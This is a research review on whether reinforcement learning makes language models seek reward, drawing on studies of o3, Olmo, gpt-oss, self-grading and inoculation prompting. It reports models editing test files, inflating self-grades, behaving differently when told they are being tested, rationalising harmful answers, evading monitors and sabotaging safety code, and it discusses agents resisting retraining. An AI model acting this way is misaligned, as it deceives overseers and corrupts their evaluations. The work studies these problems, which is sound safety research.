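Nobody knows what o3's goals are, so the researchers first tried the method on models whose goals they had chosen. They told gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to act on behalf of the user, the grader or the leadership in office scenarios full of conflicting documents. They kept the attempts in which it did so, rewrote the reasoning to make pleasing that party look like the model's own goal, and trained a separate model for each party on the results.

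On short Python problems, the method identified the right party for all three models. For example, the model trained to please graders had a gap of 81 points when the grader and the user disagreed about list comprehensions. In the other three tests, however, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader when the two disagreed, though less than gpt-oss-120b had before this training. Højmark and colleagues think the training had not fully overcome the original model's leaning. Alternatively, the method itself may be slightly biased towards graders, which would affect the size of a gap but not its growth between checkpoints.

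These three models acquired their aims from a small set of examples, so they may have learned something shallower than a goal. For a harder test, Højmark and colleagues used two models that Redwood Research had independently trained by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Both had learned to pass the tests by editing the test files.

| Model | Average gap before training that rewarded hacking | Average gap after it |
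|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The gaps are for list comprehensions on short Python problems. They match Redwood Research's earlier impression that gpt-oss-120b adopted hacking more thoroughly than Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model.

This result connects control of the grader with knowledge of it. During training, the two models could control their grader by rewriting its tests, and reward reinforced this behavior. Afterwards, a grader's preferences had more influence on them, even in a choice unrelated to editing tests. If training had taught them only to edit tests, it should not have changed their choice of loops. It seems to have also strengthened a more general tendency to follow the grader's preferences, much as *Physics of RL* assumes that reward-seeking carries over from one task to the next. The comparison doesn't show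 whether the control was necessary. Training that rewarded honest solutions to the same problems would help to settle that, and the o3 checkpoints suggest that the gap can grow without training designed to produce hacking.

### No effect in Olmo 3

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, made as a project for ARENA, a course in AI safety research. Olmo 3 is a good candidate because its developer, Ai2, publishes nearly everything about it. According to Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement, the release covers the whole "model flow", and results can be traced to the training data. The published checkpoints include versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers. The attempt did not reproduce the effect, as Olmo sided with its grader no more after reinforcement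 learning than before.

One explanation is that Olmo's training doesn't produce reward-seeking. This is consistent with Christiano's argument, because selection favours aiming at the grader only when the grader makes mistakes that a policy can predict. If Olmo's graders seldom rewarded a wrong answer, a model that solved the problems would have earned about as much reward as one that aimed at the grader. Olmo may also have had too little training of this kind, or been too weak a reasoner, for thinking about graders to increase its reward.

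Olmo seems to have had some awareness of its situation after reinforcement learning. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* describes two 32-billion-parameter versions that differ only in that one had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. That version mentioned the possibility of being tested roughly twice as often. However, a model can recognize a test without adjusting its behavior to what the tester wants, and Olmo may be an example.

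Alternatively, the method may have missed something. Højmark and colleagues revised their documents and training recipe many times before getting reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean either no reward-seeking or a poor setup. Kimi K2.5 shows how this might happen. It certainly hacked its tests, yet its gap was only 15 points. That gap was measured with documents about OpenAI's leadership and grader, which a Chinese model has little reason to regard as its own. Any mismatch between the documents and Olmo's idea of its grader would shrink the gap in the same way. A gap can also stay flat because the model gives the grader and the other party equal weight both before and after.

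How much the null result should move us depends on how often the method fails on an unfamiliar model. Suppose someone thought it equally likely that Olmo's training had or hadn't made it more reward-seeking, and that the method would miss a real increase half the time. After the null result, the probability of an increase would be

(0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3

If the method missed only one increase in ten, the probability would fall to about 9%.

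A model that hacks would be a useful positive control. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained open models, including a small Olmo, on tasks that allowed reward hacking. If the documents produced a large gap in an Olmo that hacks and none in the ordinary Olmo, the null result would be convincing. This test could use the code and documents already published by vigji and by Højmark and colleagues.

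For now, the Olmo result is a good reason not to generalise from o3 to every model trained with reinforcement learning. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, goes beyond the evidence in saying that models now fairly generally seek reward. He supervised the o3 study and has seen many more transcripts than most people, but the measured increase comes from one training run.

### Telling a model that someone is testing it

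A simpler way to change a model's knowledge is to tell it that it is being tested. When Claude Fable 5.2 was told this, its rate of shortcuts fell from 34% to 7%. The rate for Claude Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. Being told about the test gives a model no new control over its score, so this comparison, too, concerns knowledge rather than control.

The drop in Fable 5.2 has at least two explanations. Meinke describes a model that sees how it could write the expected test answers into its program, reasons that a grader would probably notice, and so solves the problem properly. This model seeks reward but doesn't hack. If Fable 5.2 works like that, its good behaviour depends on its belief that someone is checking. But a model that only wanted to do what people intended might also change its behaviour, because it would infer from the word "test" that they want to see what it can do unaided.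 In the same way, an office worker who uses a calculator every day will put it away for a test of mental arithmetic.

The belief contrast was designed for this kind of ambiguity. Researchers could teach one copy of Fable 5.2 that graders reward shortcuts while users dislike them, and teach another copy the reverse. If the model took fewer shortcuts only to avoid being penalized by a grader, the first copy should take more of them. Fable 5.1's behavior is hard to explain either way. It may not have believed the statement, it may not have regarded its behavior as a shortcut, or its shortcuts may have been habits that beliefs about graders would not change.

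A commenter on the o3 study wondered whether the fake documents work only because models haven't yet learned to distrust their training data. Højmark and colleagues also worry that a future model might recognise an implanted belief and behave as it thinks the researchers would like, which would bring back the problem they had with prompts.

### Letting a model grade itself

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) reversed the design of the belief experiments by keeping what the model was told fixed and changing its control over the reward. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do a task and then grade their own answer between 0 and 1. In one condition, the grade was the reward. In another, the model got the same prompt and graded itself, but the reward depended only on the true quality of the answer. A third condition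 had no self-grading. The tasks were single-digit arithmetic, deciding whether a film review was positive, and summarising a news article in one sentence.

When the grade was the reward, Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95, while their measured quality was about 0.05. With outside grading, both were about 0.20. Quality here means overlap with the wording of a reference summary, so 0.20 is not as poor a score as it seems. The average grade exceeded the true quality by about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and by about 0.55 when it wasn't.

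Control over the reward explains the difference of 0.37. The other 0.55 is overconfidence that appears even when a high grade earns nothing. Some of that overconfidence may be a side effect of the training method, because the reward for a good summary also strengthens any flattering grade that happens to come with it.

Grade inflation was smaller on clearer tasks. The excess was about 0.20 for film reviews when the grade was the reward, and close to zero or negative for film reviews and arithmetic when it wasn't. Mistral still got about 75% of its sums right while it inflated its grades. Control over the reward removes the pressure to do the task well, but the model doesn't necessarily lose an ability it already has.

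Africa and Ting also prove that inflating the grade is the best policy if honest work earns at most r on average, with r below 1, and a grade of 1 is always available. Choosing the grade of 1 then beats any honest action by at least 1 − r, however much the agent cares about the future. Turner's point that training may never find the best policy hardly applies here, because the model already tended to give itself high grades. Suppose it gives itself a 1 half the time and 0.5 otherwise, for an average of 0.75. The average push towards the top grade is the probability of choosing it times its advantage over the average grade, or 0.5 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.125 per choice. That is more than a thousand times the push towards the button that Turner's robot presses once in a million choices.

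Control was enough to produce wireheading in these models, without any extra knowledge of how the reward worked. The prompt was identical whether or not the grade counted towards reward, and credit assignment was enough to teach the behaviour, as it was for the rats with a lever. It is unknown whether the trained models had any beliefs about reward. They were small, and the route to high reward was very simple. Africa and Ting expect that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when they don't count towards reward, for instance to influence whether its developers release it.

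### Whether good character protects a model

On Turner's account, an agent that already cares about something should resist a reward that would change what it cares about. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, give some idea of how well an agent can do this when it doesn't control its own training. They first taught gpt-oss-20b, a smaller counterpart of gpt-oss-120b, a character with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, be pro-America, and prefer six named cheeses. They included the last two because the original model had no such preferences, so following these rules shows how much of the character a model has learned. By the end, the models nearly always chose one of the named cheeses.

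The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking the rules. In one experiment, they rewarded answers to harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. After 60 steps of training, the share of these requests that the original gpt-oss-20b answered harmfully rose from 8% to 82%. The models with a character reached 60% after 60 steps and had caught up with the original by 120. Rewarding them at the same time for following the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed them further, but they still reached 65%.

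A simple example shows roughly why character would delay this outcome without preventing it. Suppose training samples eight answers to each request. If a model gives a harmful answer 8% of the time, about 49% of these groups will contain at least one. If it does so 1% of the time, about 8% of groups will. Each harmful answer earns a high reward, which makes the next one more likely. Only a model that never gave a harmful answer would be safe, because training would then have none to reinforce.

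Even the delay may have had little to do with values, because a model that learned the same character without the rule against harm resisted for about as long. The models with a character still reasoned about their rules, but before 92% of their harmful answers they argued that the rules didn't apply, in one case because a homemade knife was "just a small weapon". The original model argued this way before 34% of its harmful answers and otherwise tended to treat the request as a problem to solve. Reminding the trained models of their constitution fell far short of restoring their refusals.

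In a second experiment, the models worked in programming environments where they could cheat. The original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on new problems that could be passed only by cheating, because their tests contradicted the instructions. The models with a character also learned to cheat, despite the rule against gaming evaluations, and automatic monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating.

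Character did make a difference on one set of test prompts, which reveal an exploitable grading rule. For example, a thank-you note might score points for each phrase like "grateful". The models with a character exploited these rules less than the original model did, even after both had learned to cheat at programming. The models knew how the grader worked, and what they had learned before affected how much they exploited it. This difference appeared on short writing tasks, which were unlike the programming tasks that had rewarded cheating.

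Khursheed and colleagues didn't vary what the models knew about their graders or how much the models could influence them, so their results don't separate the effects of knowledge and influence. The results are relevant to whether prior values act as a restraint, but these models couldn't avoid any update because the researchers chose every prompt and reward. Five rules taught to a small model are also a limited substitute for an adult's concerns, or for the training a large company gives its main product.

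### Permission to exploit the grader

Another approach changes what an exploit means without changing what the model knows or controls. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, gave a model information about ways to cheat programming tests, then trained it in real environments where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat. It also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to tests, and sometimes tried to sabotage the code of a safety research project.

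The researchers repeated the training with a line in the prompt saying that exploiting the grader was acceptable, a technique known as inoculation prompting. The model still cheated in nearly every attempt, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. Højmark and colleagues explain the technique as a way to reduce the conflict between what the developers intend and what the grader rewards. On this account, a model that cheats for reward isn't practising disobedience, because the developers have allowed the cheating.

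Changing what the model is permitted to do can't show whether knowledge or control leads it to cheat, since it had both throughout. It does show that the same exploits, earning the same rewards, can leave a model with quite different dispositions. This supports Turner's claim that reward strengthens whatever thinking led to an action, because the thinking behind a permitted exploit differs from the thinking behind a forbidden one. It also supports Christiano, because the exploits spread whether or not they were permitted.

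As a safety measure, it has the obvious drawback that developers still end up with a model that cheats. It also doesn't always stop the model from becoming misaligned in other ways. Khursheed and colleagues cite an experiment by Jose and Stastny (2026) in which documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable failed to prevent wider misalignment once the model had learned to hack. Højmark and colleagues cite another, by Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in which models given common remedies still showed misalignment when the prompt contained particular cues. A model trained with permission to hack might therefore behave well in ordinary conversation but badly in settings that resemble its old programming tasks, so developers would need to test it in those settings.

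## How strong an inference from people to AI systems can be

There are still few experiments on trained models, and most predictions about future systems rely partly on how people behave. A simple calculation helps show how strongly human behaviour can support those predictions.

### What ordinary restraint can rule out

Three hypotheses about agents that learn from reward are that they come to seek reward whatever access they have to it, that they do so only if they can perceive or alter it, and that they seldom do so even then. The evidence is that most people, who have no brain electrodes and take no strong drugs, don't organise their lives around their reward signals.

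Suppose, for illustration, that the hypotheses start equally likely. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's starting probability by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results so they add to 1.

| Hypothesis: learners seek reward | Before | Chance of ordinary restraint | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever their access | 33% | 10% | 5% |
| Only with access | 33% | 90% | 47% |
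| Seldom, even with access | 33% | 90% | 47% |

Ordinary restraint in people nearly rules out the first hypothesis and leaves the other two equally probable. Observing more restrained people wouldn't help us choose between those two, because restraint without access to the reward signal is equally likely under both.

Suppose an AI system with access would seek reward with a probability of 90% if either of the first two hypotheses is true and 10% if the third is. Looking at people lowers the forecast for that system from 63% to 52%. All of the drop comes from rejecting the first hypothesis. Someone who had never taken that hypothesis seriously and thought the other two equally likely would start at 50% and stay there.

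Only evidence from people with access to their own reward signal can distinguish the remaining two hypotheses. Suppose a trial gave healthy adults a safe, free and painless device for stimulating their reward system, and the chance that most of them would leave it alone was 20% under each of the first two hypotheses and 70% under the third. The forecast for the AI system would fall from 52% to 29% if most left it alone and rise to 70% if most used it.

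Nobody has run this trial. The closest evidence comes from drug users and patients with implants. Most people who try a drug other than nicotine don't become dependent on it, though many go on using it. Withdrawal, illness, price and stigma could each explain part of what these people do, so their behaviour is less informative than the trial would be.

The calculation also assumes that the same hypothesis is true of people and of AI systems. Suppose we are only 30% confident that the two are alike in the ways that matter, and that if they are not, the trial is no evidence about AI systems. Even if most people in the trial refused the device, the forecast would then fall from 63% to only about 53% (0.3 × 29% + 0.7 × 63%), instead of to 29%. Doubts about the comparison can therefore greatly reduce the effect of even very good evidence about people.

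### Whether people are evidence about reinforcement learning at all

Christiano and Turner argued about this comparison in the discussion of Ngo's views. Turner reasons that people do a lot of reinforcement learning and also care about many things in the world besides reward. This combination is more likely if reinforcement learning tends to produce such concern, so people are evidence that it does.

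Christiano thinks the evidence is very weak. Evolution selected animals over millions of generations for pursuing things outside their heads, so people would probably care about the world whatever reinforcement learning does by default. Evolution could choose which kind of reinforcement learning to use and add other mechanisms to it. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

P(people care about the world | reinforcement learning tends to produce such concern) ÷ P(people care about the world | reinforcement learning tends to produce reward-seekers)

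If the second probability is 80%, the ratio can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. (Christiano's comment gives the 80% as the first probability, apparently by mistake, since the limit follows only if it is the second.) Christiano adds that "reinforcement learning" is a loose term here and that people differ from neural networks in many other ways. He says that, after allowing for both, the human case shifts his odds about trained networks by less than 10%.

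Turner puts the second probability at about 20%. If the first is 90%, the ratio of the first to the second is 4.5 with Turner's figure and about 1.1 with Christiano's. Someone who started at even odds would end up 82% confident in Turner's conclusion using Turner's figure, or 53% confident using Christiano's.

Turner and Christiano therefore disagree mostly about evolution. Turner doubts that there was a clear path of small, useful changes away from a desire for reward, and points out that masturbation survived although evolution might have been expected to remove it. Christiano draws nearly the opposite lesson from human pleasure-seeking. He thinks people care about reward more than he would have guessed from the amount of reinforcement learning they can do in a lifetime.

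Even Turner's larger ratio doesn't settle whether learners that can set their own reward would also come to care about the world. Most of the people in question couldn't set theirs, so their concern for the world is about equally likely whether reinforcement learning produces such concern regardless of access or only in learners without it.

Christiano objected in a comment on Turner's essay that human desires come from more than reinforcement. Byrnes replied that much depends on what counts as a reinforcement learner. The code for a planning agent includes parts that learn to predict its observations and parts that only move data around, yet programmers call the whole thing a reinforcement learning agent. A brain could likewise have an inborn circuit for regulating the heartbeat while reward shapes most of its goals. Byrnes calls this picture a conjecture and expects the psychologist Steven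 Pinker to reject it.

Turner doesn't think the comparison requires people to be pure reinforcement learners. Turner also warns against inferring a complicated learning process from complicated behaviour, since the language model GPT-3 is far more complex than the procedure that trained it.

The objection does weaken the inference, but language models aren't pure reinforcement learners either. They learn much of their behaviour by imitating text before they receive any reward. Both people and language models start with tendencies that reward didn't produce, but people's come from evolution and language models' come from human writing, so the two could respond quite differently to the same access to their reward signal.

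### A reward for other people's approval

Byrnes thinks an inborn drive, Approval Reward, makes people an especially misleading guide to AI systems. Approval Reward is a proposed part of the brain's reward function that responds to how other people seem to feel about us. When a friend is paying attention to you, you get a positive reward if they seem pleased and a negative one if they seem displeased. Imagining the friend's reaction has the same effect, but weaker. Byrnes suspects that this happens thousands of times a day.

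An essay on Byrnes's theory in the magazine Asterisk explains how an inborn circuit could respond to ideas that a person has to learn. For example, someone who makes a mistake in front of a scientist they admire feels ashamed, although the hypothalamus and brainstem have no concept of a scientist. Byrnes proposes that other circuits learn to predict these regions' reactions from the thoughts in the cortex, and that the brain computes some of its rewards from the predictions. In songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches a song the bird remembers, and the error signals are suppressed when the bird sings to a mate. This is good evidence that a brain can compute reward from its own memories, but not that people have an approval circuit, and the essay describes the theory as far from validated in its details.

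If Byrnes is right, people who show restraint may be choosing one immediate reward over another. Byrnes's example is someone saving up for a car, who seems to give up pleasure now for a benefit in three months but feels proud straight away. A person who turns down heroin may likewise get an immediate reward for doing so. An AI system without the drive that makes people feel proud of restraint would not get that reward for holding back.

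An engineer couldn't easily supply the missing drive, Approval Reward, with an ordinary reward. Suppose the engineer secretly presses a reward button whenever they see a robot following the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to end up wanting to be seen following them, and to be willing to deceive people to achieve this. Approval Reward responds to a person's thoughts as well as their visible actions, so a plan to cheat can feel shameful even if nobody will find out.

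The same theory strengthens one of Turner's arguments. Byrnes thinks people are relaxed about their values changing because their friends admire personal growth. An agent without Approval Reward would guard its existing goals more firmly, so it would have more reason than a person to avoid being retrained by a reward button. But this helps only if the agent already cares about something other than reward. Byrnes notes that an agent whose goal was reward would protect that goal too, while rewriting its reward function to return infinity.

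Byrnes's claim applies much more clearly to some systems than to others. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes considers the objection that people and language models are both evidence against the prediction of ruthless superintelligence. Byrnes replies that language models imitate people and so pick up behaviour that Approval Reward produced. Byrnes takes no position on whether this would last as the models became more powerful, not expecting them to reach human-level general intelligence. An agent that gets its abilities mainly from reinforcement learning would lack Approval Reward unless programmers wrote it in, and nobody yet knows how to do that. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes tries to work out what they should write.

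Readers have raised several objections to the theory. One thought the car example stretched it too far and couldn't see what it predicts that rival theories don't. That complaint is fair because imagined approval could explain almost any act of self-control. Comparing people might help test the theory. Byrnes thinks sociopaths have very weak Approval Reward, which suggests they should give in to direct reward more readily. Psychiatrists do find high rates of addiction among people with antisocial personality disorder, but impulsiveness could cause both the disorder and the addiction.

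Another reader suggested that asking what one's community would approve of is a sensible rule for anyone facing too many unknowns. If people learn this rule, an AI system trained among them might learn it too, without a special circuit. However, a system that follows the rule only because it usually gets good results would have no reason to follow it when it doesn't.

One reader argued that approval works well in people partly because they can't edit the part of the mind that judges them, and because other people are hard to fool. An AI system with the same drive might edit the corresponding part of itself or find cleverer ways to deceive the people around it. Byrnes shares this worry. Approval Reward may keep people from pursuing direct reward only because they can't alter Approval Reward itself.

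### How else people and models differ

A person learns from reward throughout life, but only from their own experience. In training, every attempt a language model makes changes the same weights. Suppose the chance of giving in to direct reward is 1 in 10,000 on each occasion. A person tempted once a day would expect to give in about twice in 50 years. A training run with a million attempts would contain about 100 lapses even if the chance never rose, and each successful lapse would make the next more likely. A degree of self-control that protects most people might therefore not protect a model in training.

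People also have many drives that compete with one another. Byrnes describes an agent whose satisfaction is log X + log Y, where X and Y are the amounts it gets of two things it wants. Each extra unit of one thing adds less than the last, so the agent divides its effort between the two. Someone with 16 waking hours and four equally strong drives of this kind would spend four hours on each. If they acquired an electrode and using it became a fifth drive of the same strength, they would spend 3.2 hours a day on it. Their life would look fairly normal to an observer, even though they had never refused the electrode.

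A language model in training often receives a single number for each answer, so nothing else in the reward signal competes with it. Its developers could score honesty, style and accuracy separately, but if they add the scores together, a model that can edit the total satisfies all three at once. By contrast, a person who stimulates their brain's reward system with an electrode still needs to eat. Unless pretraining has given the model strong competing values, this difference should make it pursue reward more single-mindedly than a person with equal access to their own reward signal.

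When the learner finds out about reward also matters. People learn about dopamine late, which protects them on Byrnes's blocking account. A language model reads about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so it has less of this protection. For Turner, the effect of this early knowledge depends on whether pretraining also gave the model values worth protecting, and for Christiano it mainly changes how long selection takes.

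Children see a parent's smile and a teacher's marks long before most of their adult values have formed, and many come to want praise and good marks for their own sake. A teacher resembles a language model's grader more than dopamine does, because a pupil can learn what the teacher likes but can't edit the mark. The comparison with teachers is less reassuring than the one with dopamine. It suggests that a model could come to pursue high scores for their own sake, though few pupils give up everything else for marks.

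### What each view predicts

The views differ most clearly when we specify both the kind of access and when it begins. In the table below, "early" means before training has given the model settled goals, and "late" means afterwards. The predictions concern a capable language model and are partly inferred, because the people who hold these views haven't addressed every case.

| Access to the grader | People refuse reward because of their values (Turner) | Agents want what they can see (Ngo, Byrnes) | Selection matters more than seeing (Christiano) |
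|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Little reward-seeking, though hacks can become habits | Little, unless the model often thinks about its grader | Grows if the model can predict the grader's mistakes |
| Visible but secure, early | Some, if thoughts about the grader come before rewarded actions | A strong desire for the score or another visible sign | Grows faster, because mistakes are easier to predict |
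| Visible but secure, late | Little change | A weak desire, unless scores are often surprising | Grows, but has less time to spread |
| Visible and editable, early | Tampering can become a habit and then a goal | A strong desire, which the model satisfies by editing | Editing takes over after the first few successes |
| Visible and editable, late | The model refuses, or takes control only to protect its goals | A weak desire at first, but one large reward can strengthen it | Existing goals delay editing, but don't prevent it once the model tries it |

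A grader that the model can see and edit from the start is a poor test, because all three views predict trouble. Giving the model late access to an editable grader distinguishes Turner's view from Christiano's. The best way to test whether seeing the grader matters is to use one that the model can see but can't tamper with, because reward from tampering then can't draw the model to it.

### An experiment that separates knowledge from control

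Researchers have varied a model's beliefs about its grader in one study and its control over its reward in another. A single experiment could vary both during training. Researchers would train identical copies of a language model on programming tasks, using a grader with a known mistake, such as rejecting correct programs and passing a particular kind of wrong one in 5% of tasks.

To vary what the copies know about the grader, half would first read documents that accurately describe how it works, including its mistakes. The other half would read equally long documents about unrelated software.

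To vary control, the experiment would give every copy an empty file in its sandbox. For some copies, any number written there would replace the score from the first day of training. For others, this would start halfway through training, and for the rest, the file would have no effect. The file would contain no grading rules, because some copies aren't meant to know them.

To test the effect of the grader's accuracy, the researchers would repeat all the runs with its mistakes corrected. Two levels of knowledge, three of control and two of accuracy make 12 combinations. Each would be run three times, for a total of 36 runs.

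Credit assignment could make writing in the file a habit even in a copy with no idea of reward, so counting how often each copy does it wouldn't be enough. After training, the researchers would disable the file and give every copy new kinds of task. They would use opposite beliefs about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did, to measure how far each copy sides with it. They would also have each copy choose between finishing a task and getting a higher score without finishing it.

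If Turner is right, copies that gained control halfway through should seek reward about as little as copies that never had it, and much less than copies that had it from the start. If agents come to want what they can see, knowing about the grader should increase reward-seeking even in copies without control, and correcting the grader's mistakes shouldn't remove the effect. Testing Ngo's version also requires some runs in which the copies see their scores, because reading about a grader is different from seeing the scores it gives. If Christiano is right, knowing about the grader should matter much less once the grader is accurate, while copies that gained control late should catch up with the others if training continues.

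One set of runs would not answer the question for every system. *when is reward ever the optimization target* argues that whether a system optimises reward depends on its training data, the amount of computation and how far training has converged, rather than on the name of the algorithm. The researchers would need to test several sizes of model and measure each one repeatedly during training, because a copy that ignores the file after 1,000 steps might not ignore it after 100,000.

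The experiment would also test the comparison with people. A copy that knows little about its grader and gains control of its score halfway through training is the closest match to an adult who first encounters a strong drug after years of caring about other things. If such copies try changing their score through the file and then mostly leave it alone, people who can control their own reward would be a more credible guide to models that gain such control late. No ordinary human childhood resembles the training of a copy that could write its own score from the start.
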